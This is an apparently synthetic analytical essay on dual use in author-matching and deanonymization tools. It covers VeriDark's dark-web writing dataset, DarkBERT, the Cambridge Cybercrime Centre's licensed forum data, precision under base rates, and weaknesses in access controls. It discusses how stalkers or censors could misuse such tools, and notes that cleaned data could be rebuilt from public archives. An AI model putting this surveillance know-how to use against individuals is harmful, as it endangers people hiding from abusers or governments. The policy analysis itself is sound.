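# Dual use in cybersecurity and law-enforcement machine learning: tools for investigators that also serve stalkers and censors

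## What dual use means for tools that identify and track people

A tool or dataset is dual-use when the same capability serves both a legitimate purpose and a harmful one. The term comes from arms control, where it covers technology with both civilian and military uses. It also fits machine-learning programs that help investigators identify and follow people by matching an anonymous text to its author, working out where someone took a photograph, reading license plates, searching a seized phone or sorting internet traffic. The same programs can help a stalker find a victim, or help a government find its critics and block what they write.

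Author-matching programs, for example, count features of a text that writers choose without much thought, such as how often they use "by" or "upon", and measure how close the counts come to those in other texts. When a drug vendor returns to an online market under a new name, a detective could use such a program to link the new account to the old one. A violent man could run the same program on a support forum to pick out the account of a woman who is hiding from him, and a security ministry could run it on anonymous articles to pick out a dissident. Juola (2012), in *Detecting Stylistic Deception*, observed that whistleblowers and activists need to communicate without giving away who they are, "as of course do kidnappers and terrorists".

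Dissidents sometimes use authorship analysis themselves. *Stylometry and Immigration* (Juola, 2013) describes an asylum seeker in the United States who said that he had written anonymous articles against his home government and feared going back. His lawyers asked Juola's firm to test whether he had written them, a task called authorship verification. The firm compared the three-word phrases in ten articles published under his name, ten of the anonymous articles and 160 articles by five other journalists. The anonymous articles were closest to his, at a distance of 0.884, against 0.944 to 0.958 for the other journalists. With six writers in the comparison, an unrelated writer would come closest one time in six by chance, so the evidence was weak. A second distance formula also put his articles closest, but only narrowly. The government he feared could have run the same comparison and used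 it as evidence that he was the author.

### Two senses of the term

Export law uses the older sense of dual use. The European Union's definition covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military applications, and governments can require a license to export them. Research ethics uses a wider sense that contrasts benefit with harm. According to *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, an influential 2004 American report on biotechnology and terrorism marked the change by treating research itself as the concern, whereas earlier policy had dealt with materials and technologies.

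Neither definition of dual use fits these tools well. Police work is civilian, so the civil–military test barely applies to a phone-search kit that a police force turns on journalists. The life-sciences definition quoted in *Defusing the legal and ethical minefield of epigenetic applications in the military* covers research that lends itself to direct misuse threatening public health, agriculture, the environment or national security on a broad scale, which would exclude a tool used by a stalker against one victim. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens (2026), in *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation*, argue that the label cannot settle any moral question. It describes what a technology might do, but a moral judgment must also consider the purpose and context of use.

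The definition closest to author matching comes from natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) define dual use in *Thorny Roses* as "the malicious reuse of technical and research artefacts" developed without harmful intent. They use the term for the act of misuse, while others use it for the property that makes misuse possible. They exclude unintended side effects, such as gender bias in machine translation, and tools whose main purpose they consider harmful, such as software that predicts who will reoffend.

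In this definition, Kaffee and colleagues count "violence" as harm but exclude "sanction", meaning violence that those in power regard as justified, such as a penalty for breaking the government's rules. This is a problem for anyone studying police and governments because, read literally, it leaves out a censor who jails a writer under a valid law. They probably did not intend that, since their checklist includes a question about surveillance by governments.

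The definition grew out of an anonymous online survey run from April to June 2022. Of the 256 people who took part, 48 finished. Of those 48, 77% called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% said they thought about it often or always. When asked how they prevented misuse, 31.8% said they took no steps, which was the most common answer. Another 22.7% tried to pick tasks they thought were hard to misuse. Only 37.5% felt positive about the support their institutions gave them. The sample is very small and nearly all from Europe and North America. People who care about misuse were also more likely to finish the survey, so the field as a whole probably does less to prevent it than these figures suggest.

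The respondents also rated how vulnerable their own areas of work were to misuse, on a scale from 1 to 5. Information retrieval and text mining scored lowest, at 2.7, followed by information extraction at 2.8, even though respondents named surveillance as a harm for both. Some of these averages may rest on as few as three answers. Still, an identification tool mostly extracts facts about people and searches those facts, and the people who build these components did not rate them as especially risky.

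Kaffee and colleagues turned the answers into a checklist of eight questions for researchers to answer before they publish. Five are about whether the researcher has stated the work's intended use and whether others could use it for surveillance, for military purposes, to oppress a group or to manipulate people. The other three are about whether the researcher used available resources to limit misuse, had ethics training that covered it, and got approval from an ethics board. An honest researcher publishing on author matching would have to answer yes to the surveillance question. The checklist, which its designers call a starting point, gets that admission into print. This has some value, but the checklist gives no rule for what should follow.

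### Why these tools are a hard case

The standard worry in biology is that an outsider will steal a pathogen or misuse a published method. With tools that identify people, the intended user may be the one who does the harm. An officer with a valid login can look up a former partner. This is usually called insider misuse, meaning harmful use by someone with properly granted access. A unit that traces extortionists can also be ordered to trace a columnist.

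Whether a search is good or bad depends on whether the law allows this person to run it, who the target is, what happens to the target afterward, and whether anyone else will review the search. None of that is part of the program's input, so the computation is the same either way. A developer can add a field for the user's reason, but the program can't check that the reason is true.

*HIATUS* (2022), a program announcement from IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, describes work on both systems that identify a text's author and systems that rewrite a text so that nobody can identify its author. IARPA calls these "different aspects of the same underlying challenge" and sets the teams' systems against one another, so that improvements in identification push teams to improve the rewriting. The stated uses for identification include exposing malicious information campaigns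 and, according to a page from GSA, the US government's property and purchasing agency, fighting human trafficking and online fraud. The rewriting systems are for writers who would be in danger if they were identified.

### What to ask about a tool

One crude way to measure the danger of a piece of research is to multiply the probability of a bad outcome by its severity, a method *Dual-use decision making* takes from the philosophers Miller and Selgelid. The result doesn't show who bears the risk, so a slight risk to everyone can score the same as a grave risk to people fleeing violence.

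*Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) asks how large and how near the harm is, how easily people can get the knowledge, how much skill they need, and whether anyone would notice the misuse. It also asks whether the harm is permanent, whether someone can trace its source, and whether victims can get redress. For tools that identify people, roughly the same concerns can be assessed by asking what the tool adds to what was already possible, who can obtain it, whom it exposes, how much it costs, at what scale it works, how often it errs, and what harm can be undone.

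A tool can make anonymous people easier to identify without doing anything a skilled investigator couldn't already do by hand, given enough hours. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested language models at deanonymization, which means linking an anonymous or pseudonymous account to a real person or to that person's other accounts. They argue that the models use the same clues a human would, but the price has fallen to between $1 and $4 a profile. Most pseudonymous writers had relied on being too much trouble to find, and a cheap tool removes that protection. It also exposes more people, because a search that once made sense only for a valuable target now makes sense for anybody.

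Some harms are much easier to undo than others. A platform can restore an account it suspended by mistake, but nobody can take back a woman's address once her former husband has learned it.

Error needs more care, because accuracy figures for these tools are easy to misread. Precision is the share of the matches a system reports that are correct. Recall is the share of the true matches that it finds. A system that reports only its surest matches gains precision and loses recall. The base rate is how common true matches are among everything searched, and it can swamp the other figures. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the share of non-matches that the system wrongly reports, then

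precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

The precision of a program that looks for a suspect's accounts depends on how many other people's accounts it searches. If the program finds 90% of the suspect's accounts and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else's, an investigator who has already narrowed the field to 100 accounts, ten of them the suspect's, gets nine correct matches and about one false one, a precision of 91%. If the investigator searches 100,000 accounts for the same ten, the program returns the same nine correct matches and about a thousand belonging to other people, so precision drops below 1%.

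Published tests often leave this problem out by design. Agarwal, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank*, built a system that searches documents by tens of thousands of writers for one by the same author as a given text, but in a different genre. It ranked a correct document in its top eight for 48.3% of long texts and 68.4% of medium-length ones, a large advance on earlier systems. But every query had a true match in the pool. In a real investigation, the author may not be there, and the system will still return eight candidates. Investigators can use these results as leads, but not as proof of authorship.

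The errors may also affect some people more than others. *Quantifying Misattribution Unfairness in Authorship Attribution* (2025) proposes that no author should rank among the top matches for other people's texts much more often than expected by chance. If a system fails this standard for a particular writer, that writer will repeatedly be flagged as a suspect for texts they didn't write.

### Where access can be controlled

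An access control is any rule or mechanism that decides who may obtain a dataset, model or product, or run a search on it. The earliest point to apply one is to the data or the model itself. Hagendorff describes a scale of availability from the bare idea through pseudocode, a detailed paper, training data, a trained model and source code to a ready-made product, and each step lowers the skill needed for misuse. Lermen and colleagues stopped partway along this scale, describing their attack but withholding the agent and its exact prompts. Other groups release data under a stated-purpose agreement, in which the recipient declares what the data is for and accepts limits on other uses. Once the recipient has a copy, this control depends largely on their keeping to the agreement.

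A company can instead keep the model on its own servers and choose its customers, for example by selling only to police. Exporters may also have to file an end-use statement to tell a licensing authority who will use an item and for what. Hagendorff favors this kind of central access, partly because the operator can cap how often anyone uses the tool, though he lists as a side effect that it concentrates power in a few organizations. Choosing customers also determines only which agency gets the tool, not which officer uses it or on whom.

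Controls on individual searches are meant to deal with that. The system may require a case number or a reason before it runs a search. It may also keep an audit log of who ran which search, when, and for what stated reason, though the log deters people only if somebody reads it.

Some tools also work from a list of license plates to watch for, images to detect, or websites to block. Whoever writes the list decides the tool's purpose and can quickly change it without editing the code. For example, a scanner that looks for images of child abuse will also look for a protest poster if someone adds the poster to the list.

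### Openness and restriction

The first argument for publishing these tools is that outsiders can measure how often they err, and how unevenly, only by running them. A defendant identified by a program has an interest in that testing. Restriction can also shut out the people with the least power. A rule that reserved author matching for police would have kept it from the asylum seeker's lawyers. Even Hagendorff, who wants more restriction, makes an exception for the methods of intelligence agencies, because elected representatives cannot judge methods they have never heard of.

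The other main argument is defense, and the evidence for it is mixed. *Privacy-Preserving Text Sanitization for Distributed Agents Collaboration via Disentangled Representations* (2026) reports a test on emails by seven employees of the energy company Enron. A standard author-matching program scored 0.825 on the original text, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives 0.143. Two existing tools for disguising authorship lowered the score only to 0.816 and 0.737, while a new method lowered it to 0.221. Measuring how little the older tools did required an author-matching program. But the test covered only seven authors and did not include attackers who use large language models.

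The case for restriction is that defenses may come too late. In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw holds back the details until the vendor has a patch. Hagendorff points out that some machine-learning methods have no patch. That seems right for author matching, because people can disguise what they write in the future but not the old posts that others have already archived. Juola (2020) is also pessimistic about self-protection. In *Authorship Studies and the Dark Side of Social Media Analytics*, he writes that, short of leaving social media, users could only have a person or a program rewrite everything before they post it. He concludes that the researchers who built the technology should build the protections.

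Hagendorff uses the term "forbidden knowledge" for results that call for restraint, meaning knowledge that people consider too sensitive, dangerous or taboo to produce or share. Despite the drastic term, he thinks that restricting basic research is misguided, since most machine learning has countless uses. He would mainly limit how researchers share results, through risk review before publication, staged release and disclosure to trusted recipients. He also rejects the excuse that someone else will publish anyway, because although others might, restraint spreads by example as carelessness does. *The Banality of (Automated) Evil* (2022) later defended the concept as useful to machine-learning ethics.

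His plan is weakest where it relies on the state. He suggests a national agency for artificial intelligence that would keep some sensitive findings classified. That may be reasonable for fake video. But the government is among the most likely to misuse tools that identify people, and classification would let it keep the method while preventing its critics from studying it. Kaffee and colleagues report further objections from the legal scholars Marchant and Pope: a ban on research cannot bind other countries, legislators cannot predict which findings will prove harmful, and officials can use such laws to serve narrow interests. Marchant and Pope would forbid the misuse instead of the research. That is more precise, but it requires someone to detect the misuse, and a program on a stalker's own laptop may not keep a record of how it was used.

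## VeriDark: dark-web writing samples released for a stated purpose

The dark web is the part of the internet reachable only through special software such as Tor, which hides the locations of visitors and sites. Journalists and people living under oppressive governments use it for protection, and other people use it to sell drugs. In *VeriDark*, Manolache, Brad and colleagues (2022) released a large collection of posts by people who traded there or discussed the trade, so that researchers could build programs that recognize who wrote a post. The team came from Bitdefender, a security company, and the University of Bucharest. Anyone who wants the collection must first tell the team how they plan to use it and accept a list of forbidden uses.

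VeriDark consists mainly of pairs of posts, with each pair labeled "same author" or "different authors". Two of its three sets come from the forums of Silk Road and Agora, which were among the most popular dark-web markets before they closed. The third comes from r/darknetmarkets, a section of the ordinary website Reddit where people discussed such markets.

| Source | Dates of posts | Pairs | Authors | Average words per post |
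|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agora forum | December 2013 to September 2015 | 4,631,122 | 12,159 | 143 |
| Silk Road forum | January 2011 to October 2013 | 681,211 | 30,206 | 119 |
| Reddit, r/darknetmarkets | January 2014 to May 2015 | 119,009 | 17,879 | 84 |

The team made same-author pairs from two posts under one username and different-author pairs from randomly drawn posts under two usernames, with equal numbers of each. They dropped duplicates, non-English posts and posts under 200 characters, which removed more than half of Agora's 12.6 million posts. They also replaced usernames with numbers and deleted keys and signatures from PGP, an encryption system whose keys can tie a person to accounts elsewhere.

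Manolache and colleagues label the texts as if each username were one person. If a dealer runs two accounts, some pairs of texts he wrote are labelled "different authors". They acknowledge this and expect the size of the collection to limit the effect of these errors. But investigators want to find dealers who run two accounts, and each wrong label trains the program to miss them.

### How the verifier compares two posts

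The team built its verifier from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and trained it further to judge whether the same person wrote two texts. BERT reads at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so the program has to split long posts.

It first splits each post into chunks of 254 tokens. If one post has more chunks than the other, the program drops the extra ones, so that both have the same number, *k*. It then puts the first chunk of one post beside the first chunk of the other, the second beside the second, and so on. For each pair of chunks, *Cᵢ*, the model gives a probability that one person wrote both, and the program averages these:

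P(same | A, B) = (1/*k*) × [P(same | *C*₁) + … + P(same | *Cₖ*)].

If three pairs of chunks score 0.90, 0.60 and 0.75, the result is their average, 0.75. A typical Agora post fits in a single chunk, so averaging matters only for longer posts.

The team tested the program only on authors whose posts it had never seen in training, so it had to learn how to compare any two writers rather than memorize the habits of particular dealers. That makes it useful to a detective with a new suspect, but it also means that somebody could train a verifier on drug forums and run it on people who have never visited one.

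### What the tests found in 2022

Manolache and colleagues reported their main results as AUROC, the chance, as a percentage, that the verifier scores a random same-author pair above a random different-author pair. Guessing would score 50 and a perfect verifier 100. When trained and tested on a single source, the verifier scored 93.5 on Agora, 91.0 on Silk Road and 83.6 on Reddit. Training on all three sets raised its Agora score to 94.2. An older method based on file compression scored 63.9 on Agora.

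Earlier researchers had mostly trained verifiers on fiction, especially fan fiction, where the standard excerpts average 3,920 words. When the team trained its own verifier on fan fiction, the score on Agora fell to 73.6. This is the best evidence for releasing the collection, because a police laboratory relying on the public literary data would have had a much weaker tool. Training on Silk Road posts gave a score of 88.3 on Agora, so training on one market carried over fairly well to another.

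However, no pair in VeriDark joins posts from two markets. The obvious use for police is identifying a vendor who reappears on a new market under a new name, but the team left that for future work. The posts in each set also span less than three years. *When Writing Style Drifts* (Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues, 2026) shows how much these conditions matter. It compared seven methods on more than 150,000 pairs of texts from a German fan-fiction site. The best was a much larger language model, Google's Gemma, fine-tuned for the task. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, reached at most 0.77 across genres. Scores also fell by as much as 0.21 as the gap between the two texts grew toward ten years.

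Some correct answers on VeriDark may have little to do with style. Manolache and colleagues found that the program had wrongly matched two writers who both used strings of exclamation marks and wrote "u" for "you", and had wrongly matched two posts about the same drug. In one correct match, both posts named the same vendor, drug and country, and in another, both discussed the same privacy software. Brad, Manolache and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Authorship Verification Experimental Setups*, found that verifiers did better on an earlier Reddit test when their training texts had no such names. VeriDark keeps the names and lets each user decide whether to remove them. A careless user could train a program that treats two strangers as one person because both asked how to stay anonymous.

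### Matching market talk to ordinary comments

A smaller test came closer to unmasking people. The team chose ten of the most active users of r/darknetmarkets who had also commented elsewhere on Reddit. They trained a program on these users' comments about the markets, then tested whether it could identify which of the ten had written other comments. It was right 84.6% of the time on further market comments and 81.2% of the time on comments about unrelated subjects.

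All ten had used the same Reddit account in both places, so the test exposed nobody, and none of the comments came from a Tor forum. The task was also easy because the author was always one of ten prolific writers. The team made it more realistic by adding comments from outsiders and an "other" answer. Accuracy on the ordinary comments then fell to between 73.9% and 80.4%, and was lowest when the outsiders came from the same market forum as the ten. *Foundational Study on Authorship Attribution of Japanese Web Reviews for Actor Analysis* (2026) also calls for systems that can return "no match", and warns that slang, deliberate disguise, pasted text and multiple accounts may make dark-web posts harder to attribute than shopping reviews. General-purpose language models can now try to link accounts in a similar way without special training on each suspect's posts.

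### One post against 10,000 accounts

Half of VeriDark's pairs are true matches, and a real search is nothing like that. Suppose a detective has one anonymous post and compares it with the writing of 10,000 accounts, one of which belongs to the author. Suppose also that the verifier finds 90% of true matches and wrongly accepts 5% of the rest. These are round numbers for illustration. The detective should expect 0.9 true matches and 9,999 × 0.05, or about 500, false ones:

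precision = 0.9 / (0.9 + 500) ≈ 0.18%.

On evenly mixed pairs, as in VeriDark, the same verifier would have a precision of about 95%. The example also assumes a more accurate verifier than the VeriDark program, which got about 86% of the Agora pairs right, compared with 92.5% for the verifier in the example.

Searching 10,000 accounts is not extreme, since the Agora set alone has 12,159 authors. One test in *Quantifying Misattribution Unfairness in Authorship Attribution* searched among 111,396 Reddit users, where a 5% error rate would produce about 5,570 false matches. To expect only one false match among 10,000 accounts, the detective would need an error rate of 0.01%.

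Investigators can improve their odds by comparing many posts from each account. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) found that bundling each writer's Reddit texts made verification much easier. Above all, investigators can use other evidence, such as shipping countries or the hours when an account is active, to shorten the list before they run the program and to check the names afterward.

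The same arithmetic helps a stalker who already knows roughly where to look. On a support forum with 200 members, the example verifier would return about ten wrong accounts and probably the right one. A man who knows his former wife's job and her children's ages could use those details to check all of these accounts in an evening.

### The conditions of access

Manolache and colleagues warned that "ill-intentioned third parties" could use authorship verification against vulnerable people, and that it might also expose undercover police. They released the data anyway, because researchers had been testing their methods on unsuitable texts or on private collections that nobody could compare. The methods could also help police trace users who move to another market when one is closed, since old posts are among the largest traces a user leaves. The team hoped that open work would make the methods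 more reliable and start a debate about when to use them. They suggested, among other things, training verifiers to ignore any text that contained a secret key known to undercover officers, though a criminal who learned the key could also use it to avoid identification.

The files are on Zenodo, a public repository for research data, and the team decides who may download them. The request form for *VeriDark SilkRoad1 Authorship Verification Dataset* (2022) sets three conditions. The first is that applicants must give their name, affiliation, job title and email address. The form recommends an institutional address but accepts a personal one, which helps independent researchers and also makes it easier to apply under a false identity.

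Applicants must then describe their intended use. The published terms give no standard for judging the answer, and any member of the project can approve a request.

The third condition is a promise to use the data ethically, followed by seven examples of forbidden use. One is training language models or similar text generators on the posts, some of which are violent or offensive. This rule has become harder to apply, because the best verifier that Kiefer and colleagues tested is a text generator fine-tuned to answer yes or no, and it is unclear whether the rule would allow it.

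Three of the prohibitions protect the police. Users may not build algorithms that could help criminals evade law enforcement, that aim to unmask undercover officers, or that could interfere with law-enforcement agencies' work. Another prohibits algorithms that could lead to a violation of any article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Article 12 protects people from arbitrary interference with their privacy. Almost any author-matching program could lead to such interference, so the prohibition, taken literally, would forbid the research the team released the data for.

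Another prohibition covers algorithms built "with the purpose of exposing" reporters, politicians, leakers, whistleblowers, dissidents, or anyone who speaks out about a perceived injustice of any kind. A Silk Road member who argued on the forum that drug laws were unjust would seem to be protected. The last prohibition covers algorithms that help anyone discriminate on grounds such as race, religion or political views.

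The rule on dissidents is narrow because it depends on why someone built the algorithm. A researcher who builds a general verifier to trace drug dealers keeps the promise, even if a security ministry that made no such promise later runs the program on newspaper columnists. The examples in the terms are about building algorithms, and no rule covers handing over a trained one.

The rules also conflict when the police enforce censorship. In a country where insulting the president is a crime, an anonymous author who does so is a criminal, and the officers looking for the author are law enforcement. A researcher who builds a tool to find the author breaks the rule that protects dissidents, while one who builds a tool to hide the author breaks the rules against helping criminals evade the police and interfering with police work. The terms don't define law enforcement or rank the rules. The human-rights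 rule probably favors the author, since the declaration also protects free expression, but readers have to make that argument themselves.

Defensive research has the same problem in freer countries. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* describes software that produces substitute text that is harder for verifiers to link to the writer. A drug vendor could use it as easily as a whistleblower, so it "could aid criminals". A strict reading of VeriDark's stated purpose would keep the software's developers from testing it on the dataset, although some of the people who most need protection write on the dark web.

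### After the download

The published terms describe a check before applicants get the dataset, but none afterward. They don't require progress reports, renewal, an audit or deletion of the files, and they set no penalty for breaking the promise. According to the form, the team will use applicants' personal details "just for deciding whether access to the dataset should be granted". Taken literally, this would stop the team from emailing recipients a year later to ask what they had built. The team may follow up privately, but neither the paper nor the form gives figures for requests, refusals or violations.

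The limits on sharing are weak as well. The team does "not encourage" recipients to pass the data on without consent, but does not forbid it. The team also places the data under the Creative Commons license CC BY 4.0, which ordinarily lets people copy, share and adapt a work, even commercially, if they credit its makers. A recipient who wanted to share the files could cite the license. Bitdefender and the university could have asked for a signed legal agreement instead, as the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre does for its research data.

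The people who wrote the posts had even less say, because nobody told them about the project. The team discussed the ethics at length with security colleagues but held no formal ethics review and did not assess the data-protection risks. Writers can use an online form to ask for personal material to be removed, but they would first have to know that their posts were in a restricted collection, where numbers have replaced usernames. Asking could also connect their real identity to the account.

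### The archives anyone can download

The form controls access only to the cleaned version. The market posts came from a public archive of about 40 dark-web market forums, which Gwern Branwen compiled and released without copyright restrictions. The Reddit posts came from a public copy of the site's comments up to 2015. These sources still contain the usernames and PGP material that the team removed.

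Manolache and colleagues acknowledge this, and they withheld their cleaning code because others could easily have used it to rebuild the collection with the sensitive details left in. But their paper describes the main steps, and a competent programmer could recreate the code. A rejected applicant who did this would lose some time and end up with a more revealing version of the data. The form does keep the ready-made package from people who can't program, and it shows applicants the forbidden uses.

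Other researchers have taken data directly from public sources, so VeriDark's terms did not apply to their work. The web page for Branwen's archive, *‘DNM Archives’ directory*, lists several author-matching projects that used it, including one on tracking writers across markets. *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning* (2026), a thesis on tracing traffickers, used other public copies of the markets, with more than 100,000 advertisements from Agora alone.

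That may help explain why little use of VeriDark is on record. Kiefer and colleagues cite it among the existing collections but ran their tests on other data, and experiments on it by other groups are hard to find. There is no well-known case of police, or anyone else, using it to identify a person. The lack of known cases is weak evidence of whether the terms work, because a list of suspects doesn't show which posts the program that produced it was trained on.

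### DarkBERT's stricter terms

Jin, Jang and colleagues (2023) faced a similar decision with *DarkBERT* and withheld more. DarkBERT is a language model from the South Korean security company S2W, trained on a crawl of about 6.1 million dark-web pages. They designed it to classify pages and fill in missing words, and did not test it on matching texts by author. At detecting sites where ransomware gangs publish stolen files, it had an F1 score of 84.1 out of 100, compared with 70.8 for the better of two ordinary BERT models on the same cleaned text.

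DarkBERT's team trained one version of the model on raw text and another on text with sensitive details such as email addresses and phone numbers masked or removed. They planned to release only the second version, and reported that they could not extract private information from it. They also withheld the training text, so recipients get only a model from which the original pages should be hard to recover. VeriDark gives its recipients the posts themselves.

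On the discussion page for *DarkBERT* (2023) at the model-sharing site Hugging Face, one of the researchers explained that a consent form would limit access to academic research. PromptLayer's summary of the *DarkBERT* terms lists three requirements: an institutional email address, a stated research purpose and manual review of each request. Recipients may not share the model. These rules are stricter than VeriDark's on email addresses and sharing, but they also rely on what applicants say when they request access.

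In the summer of 2023, a seller of criminal software who called himself CanadianKingpin12 claimed to have access to DarkBERT. Datanami's *From WormGPT to DarkBERT GenAI Boosting Cybercriminal Capabilities* (2023) reported that it was unclear whether he did. *New AI Threats Emerge as FraudGPT Creator Unleashes DarkBERT and DarkBART* (Basan, 2023) reported that Daniel Kelley, a security researcher who had posed as a buyer, speculated that the seller had obtained the model by pretending to want it for research. Nobody has shown that this happened. The seller may have used only the name, since he also promised help with writing malware and manipulating victims, which S2W did not build DarkBERT to do.

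The academic-use limit does not apply to S2W's own business. S2W's *Beyond General LLMs* (2025) describes DarkBERT as part of the company's products, which track ransomware groups and sales of drugs and weapons. The World Economic Forum's company profile, *S2W*, lists international investigative agencies among S2W's customers. Those agencies can use DarkBERT by buying the product, and the research terms do not limit whom they investigate with it.

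## The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre: research data under legal agreement

The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, a research group at the University of Cambridge, has collected data on online crime since October 2015 and licenses it to academics elsewhere. Cambridge signs a contract with the applicant's university, whereas applicants for VeriDark's data make a personal promise on a request form.

Richard Clayton, the Centre's director until at least 2020, had spent two decades studying spam, phishing and other abuse, often with data that companies gave him in confidence. Nobody else could check the results, and the Centre grew out of that problem. In the slides for a 2020 talk, *Cambridge Cybercrime Centre*, Clayton (2020) wrote that this "does not really look like science". The Centre therefore shares data as soon as it arrives. Clayton (2021), in *WOMBIR Jan 2021*, added that sometimes nobody at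 the Centre has looked at it first. Sharing it quickly matters because data on cybercrime soon goes stale, but it also means that the Centre can send out posts without knowing whom they expose.

The Centre's main collection, CrimeBB, consists of posts from forums where people discuss hacking and trade in stolen accounts, malware and attack services. It held 48 million posts from four forums when Pastrana, Thomas and colleagues first described it in *CrimeBB* (2018). By 2025 it held more than 129 million from 40 forums in six languages, the oldest from 2002, according to *A ten-year review of the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre* (Pankow, Hutchings and Clayton, 2025). A second collection, ExtremeBB, held 71.5 million posts from 17 forums for white supremacists, misogynists and organized harassers. The Centre collects only the text, partly because downloading images automatically could bring in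 illegal ones.

These collections could help a stalker as well as a criminologist. Vu, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *ExtremeBB*, counted about 10.5 million posts from Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members have stalked people online and published their personal details. A stalker looking for one of their targets could search years of posts at once. The collection also includes complete copies of forums that have since gone offline.

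### What a university agrees to

According to *An Assessment of the Usability of Cybercrime Datasets* (Pete and Chua, 2019), an applicant first briefly describes the research project so that the Centre can judge whether the data is relevant. Cambridge and the applicant's institution then sign the license. Clayton's slides state that the purpose must be to tackle cybercrime, because some of the data comes from companies that supply it for that purpose. The Centre might make exceptions for data it has gathered itself, including the forum posts. Clayton was willing to negotiate with suppliers but not much with recipients.

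Vu and colleagues give the fullest published account of the terms. Licensees may use the data only for research, must have every project approved by an ethics committee at their own institution, and must make the results public. A licensee who leaks the data breaches the contract, whether by exposing the posts directly or by carelessly publishing a model from which someone could extract them. *No Easy Way Out* (2023), a study of attempts to shut down an extremist forum, adds that licensees must keep the Centre informed about their findings. They must also credit the Centre in their papers.

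These conditions would stop many people who could get the data through a web form. A stalker who applied from a personal email address would need a university to sign for him and an ethics committee to approve his project. A security ministry could work through a friendly university, but the university would have to publish what it found. The stated purpose is a weaker barrier in countries where criticizing the government online is a cybercrime.

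The terms do much less against insider misuse. A lecturer with an approved project can download the whole database and search it for a former partner on his own computer, where Cambridge can't see the search. The Centre also offers PostCog, a website for searching the collections, but users can export their results, and licensees can still download the full files.

Ethics committees may also pay little attention to individual searches once they have approved a project. One psychology professor told Pankow and colleagues that he "already had the ethics for CrimeBB", so his doctoral students had the data almost from their first day, which saved them months. Cambridge therefore relies heavily on other universities to supervise people it may never meet.

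The forum members never agreed to take part. Pastrana and colleagues defend this by citing British Society of Criminology guidelines, under which researchers might not need consent if the data is public and they study collective behavior without trying to identify members. *Identifying and Collecting Public Domain Data for Tracking Cybercrime and Online Extremism* (Wilson, Vu and colleagues, 2024) advises researchers to avoid long quotations, because readers could use them to trace the person who wrote them.

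That defense barely covers some research with the Centre's data. Pankow and colleagues describe one method that links accounts through shared email addresses and cryptocurrency wallets, and another that matches short pieces of computer code by author. Both help researchers tell how many people are behind a forum's accounts. They would also help someone follow one person from account to account, although they don't necessarily reveal the person's name.

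Like VeriDark's terms, the ban on leaks, as Vu and colleagues describe it, would not stop a licensee from handing over a trained author-matching program if nobody could extract the posts from it, but the research-only rule and the ethics committee might.

### What the ten-year review measured

By February 2020, about 100 researchers in 33 groups had signed up. By 2025, the agreements covered 473 scholars at 109 institutions in 31 countries. Pankow and colleagues examined what these people had done with the data and what had made it hard to use. Their three-part review was internal, since Clayton helped write it.

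The first part was a search for publications, which found 203 connected to the Centre. Of these, 131 used its data, and researchers with no current affiliation to the Centre wrote 51 of those. For the second part, the team sent a survey to 452 people who had signed agreements. Seventy-four invitations bounced, and 44 people completed the survey, about 12% of those it reached. The third part was ten interview sessions with twelve people: the founding and current directors, two other researchers from the Centre and eight outside users.

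Many respondents said they could not have done their research without the Centre's data. Some of the resulting studies are directly useful to the police. One measured the effect of an international operation, begun in late 2022, against websites that sell attacks to knock other sites offline. Attacks fell by 20–40% at first but returned to their old level within about six weeks. Another study found that forum members had discussed DarkComet, a program for secretly controlling other people's computers, several years before official security reports did. A third examined people who turned to hacking forums after a breakup for tools to stalk or harass a former partner.

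Delay was one of the main complaints. Of those who rated the Centre's response time, 23.1% were dissatisfied, the highest figure for any part of the application process. One doctoral student sent a reminder, feeling that the Centre had forgotten the application. The review attributes some of the delay to negotiations with the recipient's university, which the Centre often can't speed up. Most people (83.3%) rated the application form favorably. Setting up the database was another common problem, reported by 32%.

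These figures probably understate the burden of the formal approach. The team surveyed only people who had completed an agreement, so they did not hear from applicants who gave up or whose universities refused to sign. The survey may also have missed junior researchers, who change jobs often, because some invitations bounced.

The review did not check for misuse. Neither the 47 survey questions nor the interview guide covered leaks, breaches or harmful searches. Respondents could report that their work had helped law enforcement, but they were not asked whether it had caused harm. The closest interview question was whether a university's ethics board had raised concerns. The review is good evidence that hundreds of academics will accept a contract and do useful work under it, but it can't show whether they kept to its terms.

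It does contain some indirect evidence about how well the Centre can track the use of its data. The team first tried to trace recipients to their publications but gave up because many had changed universities, shared a name with someone else or had incomplete online profiles. They then searched Google Scholar for the Centre's name, which licensees must credit, and added by hand a few papers they knew had used the data without naming the Centre. The Centre is unlikely to notice a private search of the data if it struggles to find even published research, which researchers have good reason to advertise.

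Many more people have requested data than have published with it. The team counted 314 individual requests for CrimeBB and 65 publications that used it. For a collection of scam and phishing emails, they counted 76 requests and two publications. Unfinished projects and unpublished student theses explain part of the difference. But some researchers requested several collections because they couldn't tell beforehand what each contained, and then used only one. Pankow and colleagues recommend clearer descriptions on the website for users' convenience, and these would also reduce the number of unneeded copies.

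### Looser and stricter rules elsewhere

IMPACT, an American program for sharing cybersecurity data, is looser than Cambridge in one respect and stricter in another. For its most sensitive data, a coordinator confirms the researcher's affiliation and checks that the requested data suits the project, but "does not judge the merits" of the purpose or the research. The researcher must sign an agreement, and the organization that supplied the data can refuse any request, with no appeal. Researchers must also work in the United States or another location approved by the Department of Homeland Security.

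IMPACT has stricter rules about what happens after it grants access. Permission lasts 12 months, and a researcher who doesn't extend it has 30 days to dispose of the data. Researchers can't get more data until they either extend their permission or certify disposal. When a researcher changes employers, IMPACT asks the old employer for a certificate of disposal. These rules make somebody sign a statement that no copies remain, but they can't prove that the statement is true.

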